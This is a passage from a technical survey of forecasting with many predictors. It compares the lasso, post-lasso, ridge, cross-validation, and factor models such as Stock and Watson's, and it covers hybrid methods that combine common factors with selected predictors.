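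The theoretical penalty can be heavy. For 130 uncorrelated predictors, 659 months and Gaussian noise, a rule that Chetverikov recommends shrinks every estimate towards zero by about 4.2 standard errors. If five predictors have coefficients well above this and the rest have coefficients of zero, the lasso adds about 0.14v to the expected squared forecast error, nearly all of it bias. Least squares would add 0.20v with all 130 predictors and only 0.008v with the right five. Chetverikov notes that a lighter penalty than the theory allows often does better in simulations, and that the lasso's behaviour at such penalties needs more study.

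### Correcting the lasso's bias

Post-lasso keeps the predictors that the lasso selected and re-estimates their coefficients by least squares. In the census wage example, this halved the lasso's root mean squared error, from 0.08 to 0.04. Belloni and colleagues also show that post-lasso achieves the lasso's error rate even if the lasso misses some true predictors, because the missed ones are unlikely to matter much. If the lasso selects exactly the right predictors, post-lasso is as accurate as least squares with the right predictors known in advance.

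In the three-coefficient example, post-lasso gives 3.0, 1.2 and 0, the same as hard selection. It therefore also suits cases with a few large coefficients and does badly when many coefficients are close to the threshold. Refitting also removes shrinkage that would have reduced the effect of noise on the selected coefficients.

The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, corrects only part of the bias. It divides the penalty on each coefficient by the absolute value of an initial estimate, so large coefficients shrink less. With the least-squares values as initial estimates, the penalties in the example become 0.33, 0.83 and 2.5, and the coefficients become 2.67, 0.37 and 0. When there are more predictors than observations, the initial estimates must come from another method, such as ridge. The adaptive lasso can have the oracle property, so Leeb and Pötscher's warning about small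 non-zero coefficients applies to it.

### When ridge predicts well

Ridge does not need a few predictors to stand out. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) assumes that every predictor has a small, independent random effect, with the same variance for all, and derives ridge's expected squared error when k and T are both large. The best penalty, as implied by the Gaussian prior above, is k times the noise variance divided by the combined variance of the coefficients. The table applies the paper's error formula to uncorrelated predictors with this penalty. Each figure is the error added to the noise variance v.

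| Predictors | Observations | Share of variance the predictors explain | Least squares | Zero forecast | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.01v | 1.00v | 0.41v |
| 190 | 200 | 50% | 21v | 1.00v | 0.60v |
| 130 | 659 | 20% | 0.25v | 0.25v | 0.12v |
| 130 | 119 | 20% | no unique solution | 0.25v | 0.21v |

Ridge's gain over least squares is largest when the number of predictors, k, is close to the number of observations, T. With 190 predictors and 200 observations, ridge still beats the zero forecast comfortably. With 119 months, the length of the first industrial production sample, it would recover only a small part of the signal. When k is smaller than T, ridge's advantage over least squares disappears as the signal becomes very strong. When k is larger than T, ridge can explain only about T/k of the variance, even with a very strong signal, if the predictors are uncorrelated.

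Correlation among the predictors makes forecasting easier for ridge but individual coefficients harder to estimate. Dobriban and Wager prove that, for a given signal strength, a lower forecast error always comes with a higher coefficient error. When k equals T and the noise variance is one, the product of the two errors equals the signal strength. As in the common-factor example, the forecaster needs only the combined effect of predictors that move together. Ridge shrinks most along the combinations of predictors that vary least, so it is closely related to principal components.

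*L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) notes that when hidden common factors drive the data, the regression coefficients are dense, which favours methods like ridge. Chi and colleagues chose a squared penalty for their forecasting models because they saw no strong theoretical or empirical case for sparse models. However, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a sparse signal when estimating current wage growth using text from a central bank's conversations with firms.

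In simulations, choosing the wrong penalty reduced accuracy more when the signal was very sparse than when it was dense. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for ridge's expected out-of-sample R-squared and compares the lasso's simulated results with it. When the signal was dense, the lasso fell short of the formula by 0.048. When a single predictor carried the whole signal, the lasso exceeded it by 0.162. That advantage varied with the correlation between predictors, from 0.219 when they were uncorrelated to 0.104 at a correlation of 0.6. It also declined steadily as the signal spread over more predictors, and most sparse equations have more than one true predictor.

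### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best penalty λ depends on the noise and the true coefficients, which the forecaster doesn't know. Cross-validation estimates it from the data. In the ten-fold version, the forecaster divides the sample into ten parts and lists some candidate values of λ. For each value, the forecaster estimates the coefficients on nine parts, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted once. The forecaster then chooses the value with the lowest average squared error and uses it to re-estimate the coefficients on the whole sample.

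Abadie and Kasy prove that, in their setting, cross-validation yields nearly the same error as the best possible penalty when there are many coefficients. Because a single λ applies to all the coefficients, each one adds information about how well that λ works. In a simulation with only 50 coefficients, none of them zero, the best possible ridge penalty had an expected squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for cross-validation. Leeb and Pötscher showed in 2006 that no such guarantee exists when the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows. Chetverikov considers cross-validation intuitively attractive for the lasso but says that more work is needed on its theoretical properties.

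Abadie and Kasy's proof relies on independent observations, but with time series a randomly chosen test month may be almost a copy of a month used for estimation. For example, two forecasts of twelve-month growth in industrial production, made one month apart, have outcomes that share eleven months. A model that fits the noise in one outcome will seem to predict the other, so cross-validation tends to choose too light a penalty.

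Forecasters reduce this problem by taking the order of the data into account. Pesaran and Smith use ten-fold cross-validation but keep the observations within each part in their original order. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) uses Racine's hv-block method, which tests on a block of consecutive observations and discards some observations on either side of it. For twelve-month growth, each discarded stretch should cover at least eleven months. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, picks the λ with the lowest error on a separate validation period, then re-estimates the lasso on all the data up to that point. It chooses λ again every quarter so that the penalty can adapt to changing conditions. But a short validation period can make the choice of λ erratic, especially if the period includes a crisis.

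### Abadie and Kasy's comparison

Abadie and Kasy compared ridge, the lasso and pre-testing (their name for hard selection) on problems with many coefficients. In their model, each true coefficient is zero with probability p and otherwise comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The least-squares estimates are independent and have variance 1. The table gives average squared errors from simulations with 200 coefficients and a data-driven penalty. Least squares would have an average squared error of 1.

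| Share of true zeros (p) | Mean of the others (μ₀) | Spread of the others (σ₀) | Ridge | Lasso | Pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | **0.80** | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 | **0.75** | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | **0.61** | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | **0.39** | 0.55 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.55 | **0.47** |
| 95% | 4 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.19 | **0.13** |

Ridge has the lowest error of the three methods when few coefficients are zero. When more are zero, the lasso does best if the other coefficients are moderate, and pre-testing does best if most of them are far from zero and so easy to detect. Ridge cannot take advantage of zeros as such, because it can only shrink them heavily by shrinking the large coefficients in the same proportion. Its lowest possible error in this model is M/(1 + M), where M is the average squared coefficient. A few large coefficients among zeros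 therefore give the same lowest error as many small ones with the same M.

The published version of *Choosing Among Regularized Estimators in Empirical Economics* (Abadie and Kasy, 2019) calls the lasso "surprisingly robust", and its simulations support this. Across 45 combinations of p, μ₀ and σ₀ for 200 coefficients, the lasso's error was never more than 0.08 above that of the best of the three methods, whereas the largest gap was 0.29 for pre-testing and 0.55 for ridge. In this setting, a forecaster who doesn't know how the coefficients are distributed therefore risks least with the lasso.

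The lasso is robust even though the best rule in this model never sets a coefficient exactly to zero (unless all of them are zero). Suppose 75% of the true coefficients are zero and the rest have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Abadie and Kasy's formula for the best rule then shrinks the estimates from the earlier example, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, to 2.03, 0.20 and 0.04. The lasso gives almost the same values of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.

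They also applied the three methods to published economic data, using an estimate of each method's squared error:

- Ridge did best at estimating how the area where children grow up affects their later income, with an error of 0.29, compared with 0.31 for the lasso and 0.41 for pre-testing. Effects here are measured relative to the average area, so there is no reason to expect exact zeros.
- Pre-testing did best at estimating how arms makers' share prices react when conflict intensifies in countries under embargo. Companies that obey the embargo should show little reaction, while those that break it may gain.
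- The lasso did best in a wage equation with 63 coefficients, setting about a quarter of them to zero. A few estimates were so far from zero that the best ridge penalty was only 0.04, which left ridge close to least squares.

Abadie and Kasy's results do not cover cases with more coefficients than observations, such as the first industrial production sample. Their rules also treat each coefficient separately, which requires uncorrelated predictors. With real series, the forecaster would first have to replace the predictors with uncorrelated combinations of them, and the share of true zeros would then be the share among the coefficients on those combinations. An equation that is sparse in the original series can be dense in the combinations, and vice versa.

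## Factor models: summarising the predictors before forecasting

A factor model uses the first few principal components of the predictors as estimates of the common factors. These components are uncorrelated with one another. The forecaster no longer has to decide which series matter, but the method works only if the factors that move most of the series together also help to predict y.

### The two equations

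The first equation splits each predictor into a part that comes from r common factors and an idiosyncratic component e:

xᵢₜ = aᵢ₁f₁ₜ + aᵢ₂f₂ₜ + … + aᵢᵣfᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

The loading aᵢ₁ measures how strongly series i responds to the first factor. In the second equation, the variable to forecast depends on the factors and on its own past values:

yₜ₊ₕ = α + b₁f₁ₜ + … + bᵣfᵣₜ + c₀yₜ + c₁yₜ₋₁ + … + εₜ₊ₕ

With three factors and no past values, the second equation has three coefficients besides the constant. If the factors were known, estimating these coefficients from 659 months would add about 0.005v to the expected squared forecast error, compared with 0.25v for least squares on 130 predictors. The first equation has 390 loadings, but each series has 659 observations for estimating its three loadings. The loadings also can't overfit y, because they are estimated without it.

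A force that affects some series immediately and others a month later counts as two factors, its current value and its previous one. The factors are not unique. Replacing two factors with their sum and difference changes the loadings but not the forecasts, so the lack of uniqueness affects only how economists interpret the factors.

Early factor models assumed that the idiosyncratic components of different series were unrelated. That is unrealistic for, say, two measures of the money supply, which also move together for reasons other than the business cycle. Forecasters therefore use approximate factor models, which allow weak correlation among these components.

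### From many series to one forecast

Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, published in 2002, set out the procedure that became standard:

1. Convert most series to growth rates or changes, remove extreme values, and rescale each series to mean zero and variance one.
2. Compute the principal components of the rescaled series.
3. Choose how many components to keep.
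4. Regress y, h months later, on the components and perhaps on past values of y, by least squares.
5. Put the latest values of the components into the fitted equation.

Principal components are the factors and loadings that minimise the sum of squared idiosyncratic components over all series and months. Each eigenvector of X′X, where X is the table of past predictor values, gives the weights for one component, and its eigenvalue, suitably scaled, is that component's variance. For two series with a correlation of 0.6, the first component is proportional to their sum and captures 80% of their joint variance, while the second is proportional to their difference and captures the rest.

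Stock and Watson repeated all five steps every month, using only observations dated up to that month. For a twelve-month forecast made in January 1970, the regression could use components only up to January 1969, because the outcomes twelve months after any later date had not yet happened.

### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a component always reduces the unexplained variance of the predictors, so the forecaster needs a stopping rule. The usual one comes from Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*. Let V(r) be the average squared idiosyncratic component when the forecaster keeps r factors. The rule picks the r with the lowest value of

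ln V(r) + r × g

where g is a penalty that depends on k and T. An extra factor stays only if it removes a large enough share of the variance that the earlier factors left unexplained. The table gives that share for 130 series under three versions of the penalty.

| Penalty g | Share needed, 119 months | Share needed, 659 months |
|---|---|---|
| ln(kT/(k + T)) × (k + T)/(kT) | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| ln(min(k, T)) × (k + T)/(kT) | 7.4% | 4.4% |
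| ln(min(k, T))/min(k, T) | 3.9% | 3.7% |

Bai and Ng proved that such criteria find the true number of factors as k and T grow. But the criteria estimate the number of factors in the predictors, and y may depend on only some of those factors. Forecasters who care only about y can instead apply AIC or BIC to the forecasting equation, as Stock and Watson did with BIC.

### Stock and Watson's forecasts

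Stock and Watson used 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes over 1970 to 1998. Their main benchmark was an autoregression. They also tried three-variable systems, as well as equations with leading indicators, which are series that economists had already found useful for forecasting. The table gives mean squared errors at twelve months relative to the autoregression, so lower is better. For prices, the target was the change in inflation.

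| Variable | Leading indicators | One factor, past values of y | Two factors, past values of y | Two factors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
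| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 2.72 |

For real activity, two factors gave most of the improvement, and past values of y added little. For inflation, one factor was enough, but only if the forecast also used past inflation. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that two factors would work best for real activity. When BIC chose the number of factors and lags each month, the ratio was 0.57 for industrial production and 0.48 for sales, but 0.91 for employment, slightly worse than the leading indicators.

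The factor model's advantage over the leading indicators grew with the horizon. At six months, the two were almost equally accurate for industrial production, with ratios of 0.69 for the BIC-selected factor model and 0.70 for the leading indicators. At 24 months, the factor model's ratio was 0.57, while the leading indicators had a ratio of 1.09, worse than the autoregression.

These gains are large but imprecisely estimated. The standard error of the twelve-month ratio for industrial production was 0.27, because 29 years contain few separate business cycles. The forecasts also used the revised data available in May 1999, which forecasters at the time did not have. On the other hand, Stock and Watson had picked the leading indicators partly for their performance over the same decades, which made these indicators harder to beat.

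Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, report a similar test that forecasts industrial production from the 149 series with no gaps. The autoregression's typical miss was 4.9 percentage points of annual growth. The factor forecast, with the number of factors chosen by one of Bai and Ng's criteria, had a mean squared error 0.58 times the autoregression's, which implies a typical miss of 3.7 points.

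### Why a few factors may be enough

The economic argument for factor models is that a few shocks affect almost every series. A rise in interest rates, for example, affects housing starts, orders, employment and share prices. Stock and Watson point out that many modern macroeconomic models explain fluctuations with a small set of driving variables, and that the idea of a common business cycle goes back at least to Burns and Mitchell's work in the 1940s. According to Chi and colleagues, macroeconomic forecasters have relied more on factor models and ridge regression than on sparse methods because macroeconomic series move together strongly.

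The statistical case for factor models is that averaging predictors reduces noise. Economists disagree about whether unemployment, capacity utilisation or the gap between actual and potential GDP is the best measure of slack for predicting inflation. A forecast that uses only one of these measures includes its idiosyncratic component. Averaging k series whose idiosyncratic components are independent and have equal variance divides that variance by k. Extra predictors therefore help a factor model, whereas they raise the estimation error of least squares.

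Stock and Watson prove a general version of this argument. As k and T both grow, at any relative speed, principal components converge to the true factors (up to their signs), and the forecast converges to the one that known factors would give. A long sample is needed to estimate the loadings, and many series are needed to average out the idiosyncratic components. The proof requires that:

- each factor accounts for a non-negligible share of the average variance of the predictors;
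- the idiosyncratic components are only weakly correlated;
- least squares would work in the forecasting equation if the factors were known.

The result still holds if the loadings drift slowly, provided that they don't all drift together.

Simulations in the same paper measured how close the forecasts came to those from known factors, with 1 meaning identical. With five factors and 100 observations, the score was 0.93 for 100 series and 0.98 for 500. With only 25 observations on 50 series, it was 0.65. With 100 observations on 250 series, it fell to 0.71 when the factors were persistent, the idiosyncratic components were correlated, the loadings drifted and a quarter of the series were irrelevant.

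The evidence that a few shocks drive most of the variation is weaker than the evidence that factor models forecast well. In the 215 US series, six factors explained 39% of the variance and twelve explained 53%. Much of the month-to-month movement is therefore specific to individual series or small groups of them. A factor model can still forecast well if these specific movements are mostly unpredictable.

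### Why factors make the original equation dense

The earlier example with one common factor can be worked out exactly. Let each predictor be xᵢ = f + eᵢ and let y = f + u, where f, u and all the eᵢ are independent with variance one. Each predictor then has a variance of 2, a covariance of 1 with every other predictor, and a covariance of 1 with y. The best linear forecast must leave an error that is uncorrelated with every predictor. By symmetry, all the coefficients equal the same number β, so the condition is

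1 = 2β + (k − 1)β

which gives β = 1/(k + 1). With 100 predictors, every coefficient is 0.0099, so the equation is dense although y depends on a single factor.

When all k predictors are used with these coefficients, the error in the estimate of f has variance 1/(k + 1). The same formula gives a variance of 1/(s + 1) for any s of the predictors. The next table adds the extra error from estimating the coefficients from 659 observations, calculated with the least-squares formula for Gaussian predictors.

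| Forecast | Error in recovering f | Estimation adds | Total added to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 predictors | 0.167 | 0.009 | 0.176 |
| Any 25 predictors | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
| All 100 predictors | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Forecasting zero would add 1 to the error. Five predictors recover most of the signal because each is a noisy copy of the same factor. A sparse forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when the equation is fully dense, though it is still much less accurate than the average. Principal components would come close to the average, with a small additional error from estimating the weights.

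*L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* gives the general formula for the coefficients. With one factor and uncorrelated idiosyncratic components, the coefficient on predictor i is

b × (aᵢ/σᵢ²)/(1 + S)

where b is the effect of the factor on y, aᵢ is the loading, σᵢ² is the variance of the idiosyncratic component, and S is the sum of aⱼ²/σⱼ² over all the predictors. The coefficient is zero only if the loading is zero or the factor has no effect on y. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, prove that the sum of the squared coefficients tends to zero as the factors' combined influence on the predictors grows. In the example with 100 predictors, that sum is 0.0098.

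The derivation assumes that idiosyncratic components don't help to predict y. Liao and colleagues note that the forecasting equation may be sparse if they do. If y = f + c × e₁ + u in the example, the best forecast gives x₁ an extra coefficient of c and multiplies all the equal coefficients by 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the coefficient on x₁ is 0.505 and each of the others is 0.005. With c = 1, only x₁ has a nonzero coefficient. The predictors have the same factor structure in every case, so their co-movement does not by itself prove that the forecasting equation is dense.

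### Factors that miss the target

With c = 0.5, a forecast based on the factor alone would miss about 0.25 of predictable variance, however many series the forecaster collected. For example, a strike at car plants may change next month's industrial production without moving most other series. Forecasters can respond by adding individual predictors to the factors, or by using y to choose the factors.

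Principal components can also miss a common factor that matters for y if other factors dominate the predictors. In the Stock and Watson data, the first factor mainly reflected output and employment and explained 13.7% of the variance of the 215 series, more than any other factor. Used alone, it forecast industrial production no better than the autoregression. The second factor, which reflected interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, explained only 8.5% of the variance but accounted for most of the improvement over the autoregression.

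A factor that helps in one period may also stop helping. In McCracken and Ng's twelve-month forecasts of industrial production from 1990 on, adding a second factor reduced accuracy.

Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, simulated a case in which y depended only on the weaker of two factors. Twenty series depended strongly on the first factor, and another twenty depended less strongly on the second. With one principal component from all 40 series, the squared forecast error was 1.07 times the predictable variance of y, slightly worse than forecasting zero. Adding a second component cut it to 0.30. With only the twenty relevant series, one component gave an error of 0.28. Leaving out the relevant component can therefore remove the whole benefit of the factor model, while keeping an unnecessary one adds little error.

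### When more series hurt

The averaging argument assumes that the added series are about as informative as the existing ones. Boivin and Ng give a counterexample. Suppose all series respond equally to one factor, and 40 of them have independent idiosyncratic components with a variance of 1. The noise in their average has a variance of 1/40, or 0.025. Adding 60 series with an idiosyncratic variance of 5 raises it to (40 + 300)/10,000, or 0.034, so the larger dataset gives a worse estimate of the factor.

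Including each of the 40 series twice doesn't help either, because both copies contain the same noise and the variance stays at 0.025. If every pair of idiosyncratic components has a correlation of 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1, no matter how many series the forecaster adds. Principal components can give less weight to noisy series, but they don't fully account for differences in noise or for correlation among the idiosyncratic components.

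Such correlation is common in economic data. Boivin and Ng found that 115 of 147 US series had an idiosyncratic component whose correlation with that of another series was above 0.5. For two stock-price indexes, the correlation was 0.99. Statistical agencies publish many detailed series on the same subject, so a dataset that includes every available series may contain far more on industrial output, say, than on credit.

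Boivin and Ng then compared datasets by forecasting the same eight variables twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. The table gives average mean squared errors relative to an autoregression.

| Data used to estimate the factors | Series | Four real variables | Four price indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Without each series' closest match | 71 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Without the two closest matches | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
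| Same rule, updated as data arrived | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| A subset chosen by type of series | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| All series, weighted by how informative they are | 147 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The matches are the series with the most strongly correlated idiosyncratic components. Thirty-three series did about as well as all 147, but the table does not support pruning in general. It suggests that the best dataset depends on the variable being forecast. Dropping only the closest matches made forecasts of real activity worse, and the two datasets that helped most with real activity did worse on prices. The rule behind the second and third rows also used correlations from the full sample, which a forecaster would not have had. When the rule used only past data, the small gain for real variables mostly disappeared.

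Pure noise series do less damage than these results might suggest. In Boivin and Ng's simulations, adding 40 unrelated series to 40 informative ones hardly affected the estimated factors. Stock and Watson also found almost no loss when a quarter of 333 series were irrelevant, though their factors were strong. Liao and colleagues point out that irrelevant series, if they greatly outnumber informative ones, dilute the factors so much that principal components can no longer find the factors reliably.

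### Weak factors and an uncertain number

A factor is weak if it has only a small effect on most series, or a large effect on only a few. The quantity S from the coefficient formula measures its strength. Even when the loadings are known, the predictors can recover only S/(1 + S) of the factor's variance. If a factor explains half the variance of each of 130 series, S is 130 and the predictors can recover 99% of its variance. If it explains 1% of each, S is 1.3 and they can recover 57%. If a local factor explains half the variance of five series and none of the rest, S is 5 and they can recover 83%.

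In practice, the forecaster must also find the factor. Even 130 unrelated series have some chance correlations, which make their first principal component look more important than it is. In an infinite sample, all the eigenvalues would be 1, but with 119 months of independent observations, random-matrix theory gives a largest eigenvalue of about 4.2. The factor that explains 1% of every series would also produce an eigenvalue of about 4.2, so the forecaster could not distinguish it from noise. With 659 months, its eigenvalue would be 2.6, slightly above the 2.1 expected from noise. Yet the factor would account for only 2% of the variance of the predictors, too little to outweigh any of the three Bai and Ng penalties in the earlier table.

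The largest eigenvalues due to idiosyncratic components cluster around a single value. Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, estimates the number of factors by counting the eigenvalues that are clearly separate from this cluster. The method works even when the idiosyncratic components are substantially correlated, but it depends on the factors' eigenvalues growing without limit as the dataset expands, so it offers no guarantee for very weak factors. Liao and colleagues cite Onatski (2012) and Carrasco and Rossi (2016) on the difficulty of counting and recovering weak factors.

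The number of factors can be miscounted even when the factors are strong. In one of the Stock and Watson simulations, ten factors drove 100 series over 100 periods. With the correct number of factors, the forecasts scored 0.83 on the paper's measure of closeness to forecasts from the known factors. Choosing the number with the three Bai and Ng criteria gave scores of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.83, in the order of the table above. The first two criteria kept too few factors because their penalties are heavier than the third's when k and T are similar.

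### Using factor structure without estimating factors

If the number of factors is hard to determine, a forecaster can try to estimate the dense coefficients directly. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) proposes choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, subject to a limit τ on how strongly any predictor may covary with the in-sample forecast errors. The result is normally least squares if τ is zero and k is smaller than T, and every coefficient is zero if τ is large enough.

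In the one-factor example y = f + u, with the true covariances, the limit is 1 − (k + 1)β ≤ τ, and the smallest coefficients that satisfy it are (1 − τ)/(k + 1). With 100 predictors, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowers each coefficient from 0.0099 to 0.0089. This shrinks all the coefficients without setting any to zero, much as ridge does, and doesn't require estimating a factor or choosing how many there are.

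The paper proves that, as k and T grow, the forecast error approaches that of a forecast with known factors. The limit τ must fall towards zero, but slowly enough to allow for sampling error in the covariances. The proof allows for dependence over time and some weakening of the factors, but the factors cannot be arbitrarily weak.

In the paper's simulations, four factors drove both y and 100 predictors. In the weak version, the factors substantially affected only four predictors. The table gives the squared forecast error beyond the unavoidable noise. For L2-relaxation, τ was chosen using the last fifth of the estimation sample.

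| Factors | Observations | Principal components, correct number | Principal components, estimated number | L2-relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Strong | 200 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| Weak | 100 | 0.455 | 0.696 | 0.518 |
| Weak | 200 | 0.338 | 0.644 | 0.378 |

Principal components are clearly better when the factors are strong, and still better when they are weak if the forecaster knows that there are four. When the number of weak factors was instead chosen with one of Bai and Ng's criteria, the error was about as large as that of a zero forecast, roughly 0.65 under the simulation's settings. Miscounting therefore accounted for over a third of the accuracy lost to weak factors with 100 observations and about half with 200. L2-relaxation and ridge don't require choosing the number of factors, and ridge was almost as accurate as L2-relaxation when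 the factors were weak.

The paper also predicted producer-price inflation in China from the same month's figures for 64 other countries. The estimation sample had 90 months and the test sample 25. L2-relaxation had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for principal components. For prices in the building-materials industry, the figures were 0.86 and 0.79. Both tests cover the same 25 months, and the data are year-on-year growth rates, so neighbouring months share most of their information. Predicting inflation from other countries' figures for the same month is also easier than forecasting it a year ahead.

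## Combining factors with selected predictors

Forecasters can combine common factors with a few selected predictors. Advocates of this approach argue that forecasters need not choose between sparse and dense models, because both common and local shocks can help predict the same variable. Whether an equation counts as sparse also depends on how the forecaster represents the predictors.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

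The equation y = x₁ + x₂ uses both predictors. If they are replaced with their rescaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and their rescaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the same equation has a coefficient of √2 on the sum and zero on the difference. The equation y = x₁, by contrast, is sparse in the original predictors but needs both the sum and the difference. The earlier example of a variable that responds only to the first principal component is like the first equation, because it is sparse in the transformed predictors but not necessarily in the original ones.

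In the first example, the absolute coefficients sum to 2 before the change and 1.41 after it, so the lasso penalises the same forecast differently. The squared coefficients sum to 2 in both versions, so ridge gives the same forecast.

Giannone and colleagues nevertheless assess sparsity in the original series, mainly because recombining the predictors can make any equation look sparse. For example, if the weighted sum Σβᵢxᵢ is used as a predictor, it has a coefficient of one and no other predictor is needed. They conclude that it makes sense to ask whether an equation is sparse only if the predictors were chosen in advance, without reference to y or to the correlations in the sample. Using the original series also allows comparison with the lasso literature, which usually assumes that the equation is sparse in those series. Finally, economists are more tempted to interpret an equation causally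 when it contains five named series than when it contains five principal components, although a forecasting equation rarely justifies a causal interpretation.

These are good reasons for defining sparsity in the original series, but they don't oblige a forecaster to use those series.

### An equation that contains both models

Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, put the r factors and the k idiosyncratic components in the same equation:

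y = γ₁f₁ + … + γᵣfᵣ + β₁e₁ + … + βₖeₖ + ε

If every β is zero, this is a factor model. Since each eᵢ is xᵢ minus the part due to the factors, the equation can also be written with the original predictors:

y = φ₁f₁ + … + φᵣfᵣ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

Here each φ is a factor's effect beyond its effect through the predictors. If every φ is zero and only a few βs are nonzero, the model is an ordinary sparse model.

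The earlier example, y = f + 0.5e₁ + u with xᵢ = f + eᵢ, falls between the two. It can be rewritten as y = 0.5f + 0.5x₁ + u, which has two coefficients, whereas the best forecast from the 100 original series has 100. The predictable part of y has a variance of 1.25. The factor alone leaves 0.25 of this unexplained, x₁ alone leaves 0.125, and x₁ with any four other series leaves 0.042. Using x₁ with an estimate of the factor from all 100 series leaves only 0.0025.

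Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2021) make the general argument in *Bridging factor and sparse models* that a forecast that can use both the factors and the idiosyncratic components has at least as much information as one restricted to the factors or to the original series. If the coefficients are known, its expected squared error therefore cannot be larger. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them, and the extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

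Fan, Lou and Yu also propose tests of whether the simpler models are adequate. To test the factor model, they estimate the βs with a lasso, correct for the penalty's bias, and check whether the largest estimate is bigger than chance would produce. To test the sparse model, they first screen the predictors one at a time, then check whether adding the factors reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. They report that the combined model did well against both simpler ones on FRED-MD data. However, their theory assumes that observations are independent, which is not true of monthly series.

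### Letting the target choose the factors

Standard principal components ignore y. Bai and Ng proposed in 2008 that forecasters should first pick targeted predictors, meaning series with a demonstrated link to y. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the series that pass a test of their link to y. Hard thresholding tests each series separately and keeps those with a large enough t-statistic. Soft thresholding uses a method such as the lasso, which considers all the series together.
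2. Extract principal components from the remaining series only.
3. Regress y on the first few components.

According to Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, Bai and Ng advised keeping no more than 30 series. In Boivin and Ng's simulation, a single component was useless unless it came from the 20 relevant series. Targeting would be an attempt to identify those 20 from the data.

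Liao and colleagues prove that when the number of series that respond to the factors grows in proportion to T, running least squares on exactly those series cannot match the accuracy of forecasting with known factors. The third step of targeting avoids this problem because it estimates coefficients for only a few components.

Partial least squares, which Herman Wold developed in the 1960s and 1970s, keeps every series but weights each one by its covariance with y. The first component is the weighted sum of the predictors. The forecaster then removes what this component explains and repeats the calculation to get the next one. For weights of a given size, a partial least squares component has the largest possible covariance with y, rather than the largest possible variance as in principal components.

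Kelly and Pruitt's three-pass regression filter (2015) generalises this idea. It needs a proxy for the relevant factor, which can be y itself or a variable suggested by economic theory:

1. For each predictor, regress its past values on the proxy. The slope measures how strongly the predictor responds.
2. For each month, regress that month's predictor values on these slopes, across series. The new slope is the estimate of the factor in that month.
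3. Regress y on the estimated factor.

The three-pass regression filter is equivalent to partial least squares with one component when y is the proxy, the predictors are standardised and the first two passes have no constants. Kelly and Pruitt showed that the filter needs only as many factors as matter for y, even if other factors explain most of the variation in the predictors.

Using y to build the factor brings back the risk of overfitting. Suppose none of 130 independent series helps to predict y. In the sample, the first partial least squares component would still explain about k/(k + T) of the variance of y, which is 52% with 119 months and 16% with 659. The first principal component would explain less than 1%. On new data, the partial least squares forecast would add about 0.25v to the squared error with 119 months and 0.14v with 659. Real series are correlated, which reduces the problem,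 but the in-sample fit remains a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

### Removing the factors before selecting

Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, use factors to make the lasso's selections more reliable. Their method, FarmSelect, has two steps:

1. Estimate the factors by principal components and subtract their contribution from each predictor, which leaves the idiosyncratic components.
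2. Regress y on the factors and the idiosyncratic components together, with a lasso penalty on the idiosyncratic components only.

In a linear equation, this is equivalent to regressing y and every predictor on the factors, then running the lasso on the residuals.

The lasso's correlation condition is that, however many true predictors there are, regressing a useless predictor on them must give coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than one. Suppose there are ten true predictors and one common factor gives every pair of series a correlation of 0.5. Each coefficient is then 0.5/5.5, so the sum is 0.91, which is only 0.09 below the limit. In Fan, Ke and Wang's theorem, the penalty that guarantees correct selection is inversely proportional to this margin, so a small margin means a heavy penalty and more bias. Removing the factor leaves the remaining parts of the series uncorrelated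 and raises the margin to one.

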